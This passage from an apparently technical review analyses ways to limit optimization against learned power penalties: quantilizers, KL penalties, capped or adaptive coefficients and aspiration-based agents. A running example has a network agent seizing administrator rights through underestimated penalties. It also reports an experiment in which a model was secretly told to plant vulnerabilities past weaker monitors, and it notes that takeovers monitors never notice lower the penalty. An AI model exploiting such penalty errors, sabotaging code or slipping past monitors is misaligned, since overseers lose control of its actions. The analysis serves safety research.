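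The two best methods kept the model close to its base policy while requiring each reward to reach a target, its proxy point. In one, each reward's multiplier moves between 0 and 1 and loses influence once the reward reaches its target. In the other, the multiplier moves between −1 and 1, so it can also push the reward back down if it overshoots. Both scored higher than standard training with fixed weights, and the second did slightly better. Lowering the targets by 10% sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and raising them by 10% led to overoptimization.

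A designer could apply the same idea to a power penalty by lowering P̂ only to the level of ordinary work. The version with negative multipliers would be dangerous, because the agent would earn reward for gaining estimated power whenever the estimate fell below its target. A multiplier that cannot go below zero avoids this. Neither version would stop the agent from choosing C, because C and B have the same estimated penalty.

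Errors in a learned estimate can also make the multiplier too high or too low. Moskovitz and colleagues found that inaccurate value estimates early in training could make a constraint appear satisfied when it was not, or the reverse. They replaced these estimates with the rewards the model actually collected. This fix would not be enough for a power penalty if P̂ itself produced those rewards.

Finding the proxy points also requires some access to the true evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single LLM-based reward model and locates the proxy point by comparison with a gold reward model. For a power penalty, the designer would need careful measurements of P.

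### Clipping the penalty instead

A cap on λ limits how much each unit of estimated penalty lowers the score, while clipping limits the estimate itself, usually by replacing every value above a ceiling with the ceiling. In the running example, a ceiling of 5 would lower E's estimate from 30 to 5 and leave the other four unchanged. At λ = 1, E's score would then be 4, higher than A's, and the 0.1-quantilizer would choose E 8% of the time. The quantilizer's true value would fall from 4.37 to 2.45, the same as with no penalty, because the ceiling lowers an estimate that was correctly high and leaves the two underestimates uncorrected.

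A floor is more useful against D. If the designer replaced every estimate below 1 with 1, D would lose its advantage over A, and a maximizer with λ above 6 would choose A. The designer could base the floor on the lowest estimates that careful measurement has confirmed for ordinary work. But a plan with less real impact than ordinary work would then get no credit for the difference. A floor also doesn't help against C at lower coefficients.

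Capping λ and clipping P̂ at a ceiling together limit the penalty term. With λ at most 2 and P̂ at most 5, the penalty can change a plan's score by at most 10 points. Clipping P̂ alone does not limit the penalty, because λ can still grow.

### Coefficients in the AUP experiments

Turner's two AUP papers, from 2019 and 2020, tested a range of fixed values for the penalty coefficient λ. In the 2019 gridworlds, AUP scaled the penalty by the auxiliary Q-values of doing nothing, and the task usually gave a reward of 1. Small coefficients brought side effects back in the environment where the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner. Above λ = 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The scaled penalty is then 1, and the agent's reward is 1 − λ.

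The version of AUP that compares actions one step at a time left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal, so it has no reason to stay switched on or to do its task.

The same paper proves that multiplying the task reward by a constant requires multiplying λ by the same constant to keep the optimal policy unchanged. A cap on λ is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. If a later version of the task gives ten times the reward for the same work, the designer must raise the cap tenfold to allow the penalty the same influence.

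In the 2020 SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues increased λ gradually during training to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. They did this on the easiest task, in which the agent earns reward for building patterns of cells and causes side effects by disturbing existing ones. At 0.1, the default, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. It became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving as λ increased further. These values of λ are not comparable with those from 2019, because the 2020 formula does not scale the penalty.

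A coefficient that suits one task may give much less protection on another. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easiest task. In the main comparison, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects of an unpenalized agent on that task, but 63% on a version with more patterns to disturb.

In both papers, the drawback of a high coefficient was inactivity, and neither reports that the agent found a harmful plan with a falsely low penalty. But AUP always gives doing nothing a penalty of exactly zero, so an agent under a very high λ can easily do nothing instead of finding such a plan. The experiments also did not compare the learned penalty with a true one, so they could not directly show an agent exploiting errors in the learned penalty.

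### Adjusting the coefficient from observed losses

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ according to the harm that the agent actually causes. Their penalty Δ(a) resembles AUP's, but any set of scoring functions can take the place of the auxiliary Q-values. At each step the agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. The designer then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the coefficient:

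λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the average loss the designer will accept. With binary losses and α = 10%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as nine harmless ones lower it.

If every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, and there are finitely many states and actions, then above some threshold the agent always takes the baseline action. This threshold is

λ̄ = max [U(a) − U(baseline)] / Δ(a),

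over all states and all non-baseline actions a, or zero if that maximum is negative, where U is the agent's own estimate of an action's utility. The baseline action causes no loss by assumption. From a starting value λ₀ no greater than λ̄ + η, the average loss over the first T steps is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses, but only if λ can reach λ̄. A cap below λ̄ would therefore remove the guarantee. A cap at λ̄ + η would have no effect, because the controller never raises λ above that value.

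The running example shows why the condition on the penalty matters. Let the baseline action be to do nothing, with zero reward and zero penalty, and let every takeover count as a loss of 1. Without plan D, the threshold is C's reward of 10 divided by its estimated penalty of 2, which is 5. With D there is no threshold, because D has a positive reward and an estimated penalty of zero. The controller would raise λ after every takeover, the agent would move from C to D, and λ would rise forever without stopping the takeovers. If D's estimated penalty were 0.01, the threshold would be 200. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and α = 10%, the agent would carry out about 2,200 takeovers before it first did nothing.

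Overman and Bayati also calculate how scoring errors affect the threshold. Let G be the largest utility advantage of any action over the baseline, and suppose error-free scores would give every harmful action a penalty of at least κ. If the scoring errors add up to at most σ, a coefficient λ of G/(κ − 2σ) is enough to exclude harmful actions, provided κ > 2σ. With G = 10 and κ = 5, this value of λ is 2 without errors, 3.3 at σ = 1 and 10 at σ = 2. At σ = 2.5, the guarantee no longer holds. Worse scoring therefore requires a higher λ to guarantee safety, although with ordinary noise a lower λ gives better average value.

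They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that labels 13 kinds of unethical behaviour, such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each option on qualities such as honesty and harm prevention. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

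| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates came close to their targets. At the 10% target, the penalty roughly halved violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, and reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference smaller than the reported spread between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, reward fell by nearly a quarter at the same target. The coefficient did not need to be large. Its average peak was between 0.49 and 0.89 across the targets and games.

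The controller has unusually good information in these games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations for every available action, and the experiment used those labels to choose the baseline, update λ and measure the results. On a company network, the designer would not have a reliable list of which actions amount to a takeover, and if they did, they could simply forbid those actions.

Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 in a gridworld where an agent crosses cells inhabited by animals, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods harmed animals on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, but the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-λ agent. Its rate of harmful steps also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3. In one 70-step winter comparison,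 the adaptive agent visited 36 cells and harmed 55 animals, while the fixed-λ agent visited 19 cells and harmed 19. The loss counted a step the same whether one animal or several were harmed, so it did not push the controller to limit the number harmed at each step. The auxiliary Q-values were exact, so this experiment does not show how well the method works with a learned penalty.

The method needs someone to observe the losses. Random errors in those observations average out over time, and delays add extra losses only temporarily, but a consistent bias can raise the loss rate permanently. If the people monitoring the network never notice takeovers by an unfamiliar route, the controller treats each one as a harmless action and lowers λ.

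Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Even at α = 0, the guarantee allows a total loss of up to (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1. In the running example without D, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, that is 51 takeovers. Starting λ above the threshold would prevent all of them, but with α = 0 the coefficient would never fall, so the agent would do nothing forever.

### When task reward outweighs a capped penalty

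The main objection to a cap is that a large enough task reward can always outweigh the penalty. With λ at most 2 and P̂ at most 30, the penalty never exceeds 60 points. Suppose a fault in the network agent's reward meter credits E with 70 points instead of 9. At λ = 2, E's score is 10, the highest of any plan, so a maximizer openly seizes administrator rights even though the estimate is correct.

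Whether a cap is acceptable depends partly on what the designer wants. In the true value R − P, one unit of power cancels one unit of reward. If both the reward and the penalty estimate are correct, a cap of 1 or more allows the full penalty, and an agent that accepts a high penalty for an even higher reward is doing what the designer asked. This trade is a problem when the reward may be wrong, or when no amount of reward would justify a takeover.

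If the reward may be wrong, the designer can limit it too. With rewards between 0 and 10 and λ = 2, any plan with an estimated penalty above 5 scores worse than doing nothing. But the agent would then ignore any real benefit above 10. The designer can also combine the cap with a quantilizer. With the faulty meter and λ = 1.9, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose E 8% of the time, for a true value of 2.45, while a maximizer would choose E every time and get −21.

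If no reward could justify a plan, a hard limit on P̂ works better than a high coefficient. The designer could reject every plan with an estimated penalty above 10 and rank the rest by task reward alone. The faulty meter would then have no effect, because E would be rejected before the ranking. A 0.1-quantilizer using this rule has a true value of 4.38, about the same as at λ = 1. The agent gains nothing by reducing an estimate that is already below the limit, so D is no longer attractive. But C passes with an estimate of 2, and a maximizer would still choose it every time.

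## Usefulness lost against exploitation prevented

Each limit on optimization gives up some task reward to avoid some exploitation. The usefulness lost is how much less reward the agent gets than one that optimizes without restriction against a correct penalty estimate. The exploitation prevented is the drop in the expected underestimate of the penalty, compared with an agent that optimizes without restriction against the faulty estimate. In the running example, an unrestricted agent chooses plan B (the thorough overhaul, with a reward of 7) if the estimate is correct and plan C (the useful takeover) if it is faulty.

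| Policy | Reward forgone | Expected underestimate | Underestimate avoided | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.69 | 0.10 | 47.9 | 2.89 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 47.8 | 3.10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.24 | 0.48 | 47.5 | 4.37 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.742 | 0.06 | 13.1 | 34.9 | −7.90 |
| Maximizer | −3.00 | 48.0 | 0 | −40.00 |

The maximizer's figure is negative because the takeover earns more reward than B. Copying the base policy μ already prevents nearly all the exploitation, so the remaining question is how much reward an agent can recover before the underestimate grows. The 0.1-quantilizer recovers 2.45 points and adds only 0.38 to the expected underestimate.

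### How far to optimize

The estimated score is reward minus the estimated power penalty, and at λ = 1, true value is that score minus the amount by which power is underestimated. Optimizing harder therefore increases true value as long as it raises the score by more than it raises the underestimate.

As 1/β rises for a KL-regularized agent, the expected score grows at a rate equal to the score's variance, as it does in early stopping. The expected underestimate grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. At β = 5 both rates are about 0.55, and true value is close to its peak. At β = 2 the score grows at 0.88 and the underestimate at 2.25, so true value is already falling. The designer can measure the variance from the scores alone, but estimating the covariance also requires careful measurements of the true penalty P.

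A quantilizer's guarantee replaces the unknown underestimate with its upper limit, m/q. Lowering q slightly discards some of the lowest-scoring behaviour the agent has kept. This raises the guarantee only if that behaviour scores more than m/q below the average of everything kept. At q = 0.1, plan A (routine upkeep) scores 1.85 below the average and m/q is 0.98, so the designer should discard more of A. At q = 0.091, only B and C remain. B scores 0.03 below the average and m/q is 1.08, so the designer should stop. If all plans had nearly equal scores, this rule would discard nothing and the agent would copy μ.

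### The break-even chance of a misreading

The 0.1-quantilizer and the KL-regularized agent with β = 0.742 are equally far from μ, at 1.89 nats. If C is really as harmless as its estimate suggests, the KL-regularized agent has a true value of 5.23 and the quantilizer 4.85. If the estimate for C is 48 too low, the figures are −7.9 and 4.37. Choosing the quantilizer therefore costs 0.38 points in the first case and saves about 12.3 in the second. With p as the chance of a misreading, the two policies are equally good when

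12.3p = 0.38(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 3%. Above that, the quantilizer is worth its cost.

The break-even chance depends on the size of the harm. The KL-regularized agent chooses C about 26 percentage points more often, so the break-even chance is 0.38 / (0.264 × the underestimate), or about 1.44 divided by the underestimate.

| Underestimate for C if misread | Break-even chance of a misreading |
|---|---|
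| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 48 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.03% |

An underestimate of less than 1.44 points would not justify using the quantilizer, even if the designer were certain of it. A larger β doesn't make the KL penalty the better choice in this example. At β = 5, the KL-penalized agent's true value is 3.23 if C is harmless and 3.10 if it isn't, and the quantilizer does better in both cases.

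A designer who knew p for plan C in particular would need neither policy. Always choosing C has an expected true value of 8 − 48p, and always choosing B has an expected true value of 5, so the designer should have the agent choose C if p is below 6.25% and B otherwise. The limits are useful when the designer doesn't know which plans to doubt.

### Which assumptions favour which method

Carey's *When to use quantilization* compares the worst-case guarantees of maximization, quantilization and plain imitation of μ, assuming the designer knows the score of every plan and the average unseen loss under μ. The best method depends on what else the designer can assume about effects the score leaves out.

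| Assumption about unseen effects | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| They can only be harmful | Quantilization | 3.96 at q = 0.091 |
| Harm is at most c, and benefits have no limit | Maximization or imitation | 8 − c for maximization, 2.89 for imitation |
| Neither harm nor benefit has a limit | Imitation | 2.89 |

If harm is limited, maximization has the better guarantee only when c is below about 5.1. In the example c is 50, so a maximizer can guarantee only −42. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because a huge unseen benefit in the behaviour it discards could offset an equally huge harm in the behaviour it keeps, making the average under μ look harmless.

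Carey considers a limit on harm unrealistic because the actions of people or AI systems can have astronomically good or bad effects. For a fully general autonomous task, even the demonstrated actions could have complex effects far into the future, which favours imitation. Assuming that unseen effects can only be harmful may suit narrower tasks, but only under three demanding conditions: people must put everything important into either the score or their own behaviour, performing somewhat better than they do must be enough, and the agent must not give up rare behaviour with large unseen benefits.

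A quantilizer could easily violate the last condition. Suppose staff spend 1% of their time testing backups, which earns a low score but prevents losses worth 500 points each time. The quantilizer would stop running these tests and lose an average of 5 points per plan, more than it gains from all its other choices.

Learned power penalties fit the harm-only assumption better than most scores. True power under AUP is never negative, so an estimate of 30 can be at most 30 too high. Any unlimited hidden benefit would therefore have to come from the task reward.

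A commenter on Carey's post questioned whether the average loss under μ is small. If μ describes people or systems that already exploit the measure as far as they can, nothing limits how much false performance μ contains. Carey wrote that experiments were still needed to make the case for quantilizing realistic tasks, and Carey's own experiments gave it only limited support.

### The case that these limits cost too much

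One objection is that an agent held close to human behaviour can't do much that people could not do. Carey makes this point about imitation, which could produce thinking that is faster than a person's but essentially no better. Quantilization can make a plan up to 1/q times as likely as it is under μ, but this helps little when the best plans are very rare under μ.

Suppose μ would propose a harmless redesign of the network, with a score and true value of 20, one time in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it one time in a hundred million. A KL-regularized agent with β = 0.6 would choose it 99.6% of the time, because a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of a plan's rarity. But if μ also produced an equally rare takeover with a score of 21, the KL-regularized agent would choose the takeover 84% of the time. The designer can't make the agent likely to choose such rare plans without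 also making it likely to choose overrated plans with similar scores.

Even a less extreme shortage of good plans can make quantilization pointless. If μ chose B only 0.1% of the time and A correspondingly more often, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose B and C 1% of the time each. Its true value would be 2.59, compared with 2.72 for copying μ.

Designers can respond by enlarging the base policy in stages. If they verified the redesign and added it to μ with 1% probability, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it 10% of the time. This takes careful human work for each new kind of plan, and people may be unable to verify the most original ones.

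Designers can also use human behaviour as a minimum standard instead of a model to copy. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing* trains a policy to exceed the performance each demonstrator would find acceptable, without learning those levels explicitly. A novice may accept a slow, jerky landing in a lunar lander simulation as long as the lander doesn't crash, which leaves a capable system plenty of room to improve. But this approach loses the protection of staying close to μ, since a policy can exceed the standard by doing something no demonstrator would do.

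Another objection is that developers may weaken the limit. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk of a failure that may come suddenly. In the running example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected score slightly but destroys most of the true value, so a company that sees only the score has an incentive to make the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a KL penalty as the typical protection against errors in a learned reward, yet many developers have weakened or removed theirs.

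An agent that set its own limit might reduce this pressure, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold as it learns about its environment. The limit also might not last, because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Taylor's bound on delegation covers only part of this problem.

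### Aiming for enough instead of the most

Some researchers avoid putting pressure on the agent to optimize by giving it a goal it can fully meet. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, in which an agent searches its options until it finds one that is good enough. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* repeats an objection by Stuart Armstrong that a self-improving satisficer can easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximizer. A satisficer has no reason to avoid this, since a maximizer's result is also good enough.

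Aspiration-based agents instead aim for a particular expected result. An agent told to harvest 100 apples tries to harvest 100 on average, so an average of 10,000 would miss the target. As *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* explains, an agent that had to meet or exceed the target would "still be happy to maximize".

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for environments with a known model and no repeated states. The designer can set targets for several quantities at once. With a single quantity, the agent proceeds as follows:

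1. It works out which expected totals are still achievable after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action freely, for example by a safety criterion.
3. If that action would move the expected total away from the target, it picks a counterweight on the other side and chooses randomly between the two, with probabilities that restore the target.
4. It passes an achievable target on to the next state and repeats the process.

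Suppose the network agent has a target reward of 5.5 and its candidate is A, which earns 4. If the counterweight is B, which earns 7, the agent chooses each half the time, and this mix has a true value of 4. But C and E (the open seizure of administrator rights) could also serve as counterweights. If the agent picked its counterweight from B, C and E with equal probability, it would pick a way of seizing power two times in three.

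The safety of the agent therefore depends on how it selects actions, and Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria. One is KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another is "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from a given state, which they relate loosely to power-seeking. If the outcome of every action is certain and each action leads to a different state, disordering potential equals the logarithm of the number of possible futures. They advise against simply minimizing such criteria and use them only to make some actions more likely than others.

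If the agent picked the counterweight with probability proportional to μ(x) · exp(−P̂(x)), it would pick B about 99% of the time and almost never E. It would carry out C only 0.27% of the time, and its true value would be 3.87. This is good protection, but most of it comes from the base policy, because B and C have the same estimated penalty.

Aspiration-based agents may also need more accurate estimates than maximizers. An agent aiming for a particular total has to estimate how much reward each action will bring, while a maximizer only has to rank the best action first. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* used learned Q-values and reported promising results in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, but poor results in more complex settings. During training, one version underestimated its future reward, took the highest-reward actions early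 in each episode, and overshot the target. It later learned to compensate by avoiding reward near the end.

These difficulties led the project to switch from learning to planning with a known model. SatisfIA's *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* says the project has no clear conclusions yet. The approach also requires developers to write the decision algorithm by hand, which rules out agents that consist of a single trained network. Giving up maximization could therefore mean giving up not only some reward but also the most common way of building capable agents.

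### How direct the evidence is

No published experiment seems to have applied quantilization, KL regularization or early stopping to a learned penalty on power, empowerment or attainable utility. One may exist, but searches of recent papers found only related work.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* measured a similar tradeoff in software engineering by varying the penalty coefficient λ. For each of 300 real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches at different levels of effort. The researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in about half of the high-effort patches. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each patch, and the penalty measured how far those scores were from the low-effort patch's scores.

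Without the penalty, 55% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability and 29% solved the issue. When the researchers aimed for a 5% vulnerability rate, they achieved it, and 14.3% of the chosen patches solved the issue, only slightly more than the 12% from always choosing the low-effort patch. The penalty prevented most of the vulnerabilities but roughly halved the share of issues solved. However, the weaker models judged whether code looked suspicious, not how much power it gave the agent, and the method did not keep the agent close to a base policy.

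*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) combines limited optimization with an explicit measure of power, but the agent tries to increase human power instead of limiting its own. The measure counts, in bits, how many goals a person could reliably achieve. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. With the paper's suggested settings, a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has zero.

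To avoid over-optimization, Heitzig and Potham's agent is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. If one action has a long-term value of −1 and another −2, a strength setting of 5 makes the first 32 times as likely. This limits optimization relative to choosing uniformly among actions, not relative to trusted behaviour, so it has the same weakness as a quantilizer with a uniform base policy. They conclude that the approach might be safer than maximizing a direct measure of utility.

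Other researchers have built learned estimates that could serve as penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes side effects using learned Q-values, but counts only decreases in those values, so an agent would not be penalized for gaining power. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence later states, and uses the estimate for exploration.

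Using this estimator as a penalty would risk underestimates. The estimator trains a policy with a fixed number of skills and measures how well an observer could tell from the outcome which skill the policy had used. If the policy has not learned to exploit a new resource, the estimate will tend to be too low. The estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of skills, so with 16 skills the limit is 2.8 nats, even if a takeover opened up thousands of distinct outcomes.

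Researchers also lack good measurements of true power to compare with the learned estimates. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they have measured power-seeking incentives only in environments about as simple as gridworlds.

Several findings about learned rewards should still apply. Taylor's bound covers harm from power as it does any other cost, and true value can rise and then fall for the same reason as under a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting the states an agent visits works better than limiting its actions, and this advantage may matter even more for power, as in the example of the backup servers.

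The measured losses in usefulness are less likely to carry over. A stopping rule that lost 10% to 44% of the reward in small environments could lose a larger or smaller share on a real network. The curves from language-model experiments don't include losses as large as those a takeover would cause. An agent under a strong AUP penalty may also do nothing instead of exploiting errors, which isn't an option under most learned rewards.

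Reward models and attainable-utility estimates may also make different kinds of errors. A reward model often overrates a surface feature such as length, which people can notice by reading the answers. An attainable-utility estimate depends on what its Q-network has learned to do. If the main agent becomes more capable than that network, it may learn the value of administrator rights before the penalty reflects it. Researchers could test this directly in an environment small enough to compute P exactly, leaving one kind of takeover out of the penalty network's training data. They could then measure the reward and the underestimate of P under each limit as the agent became more capable.
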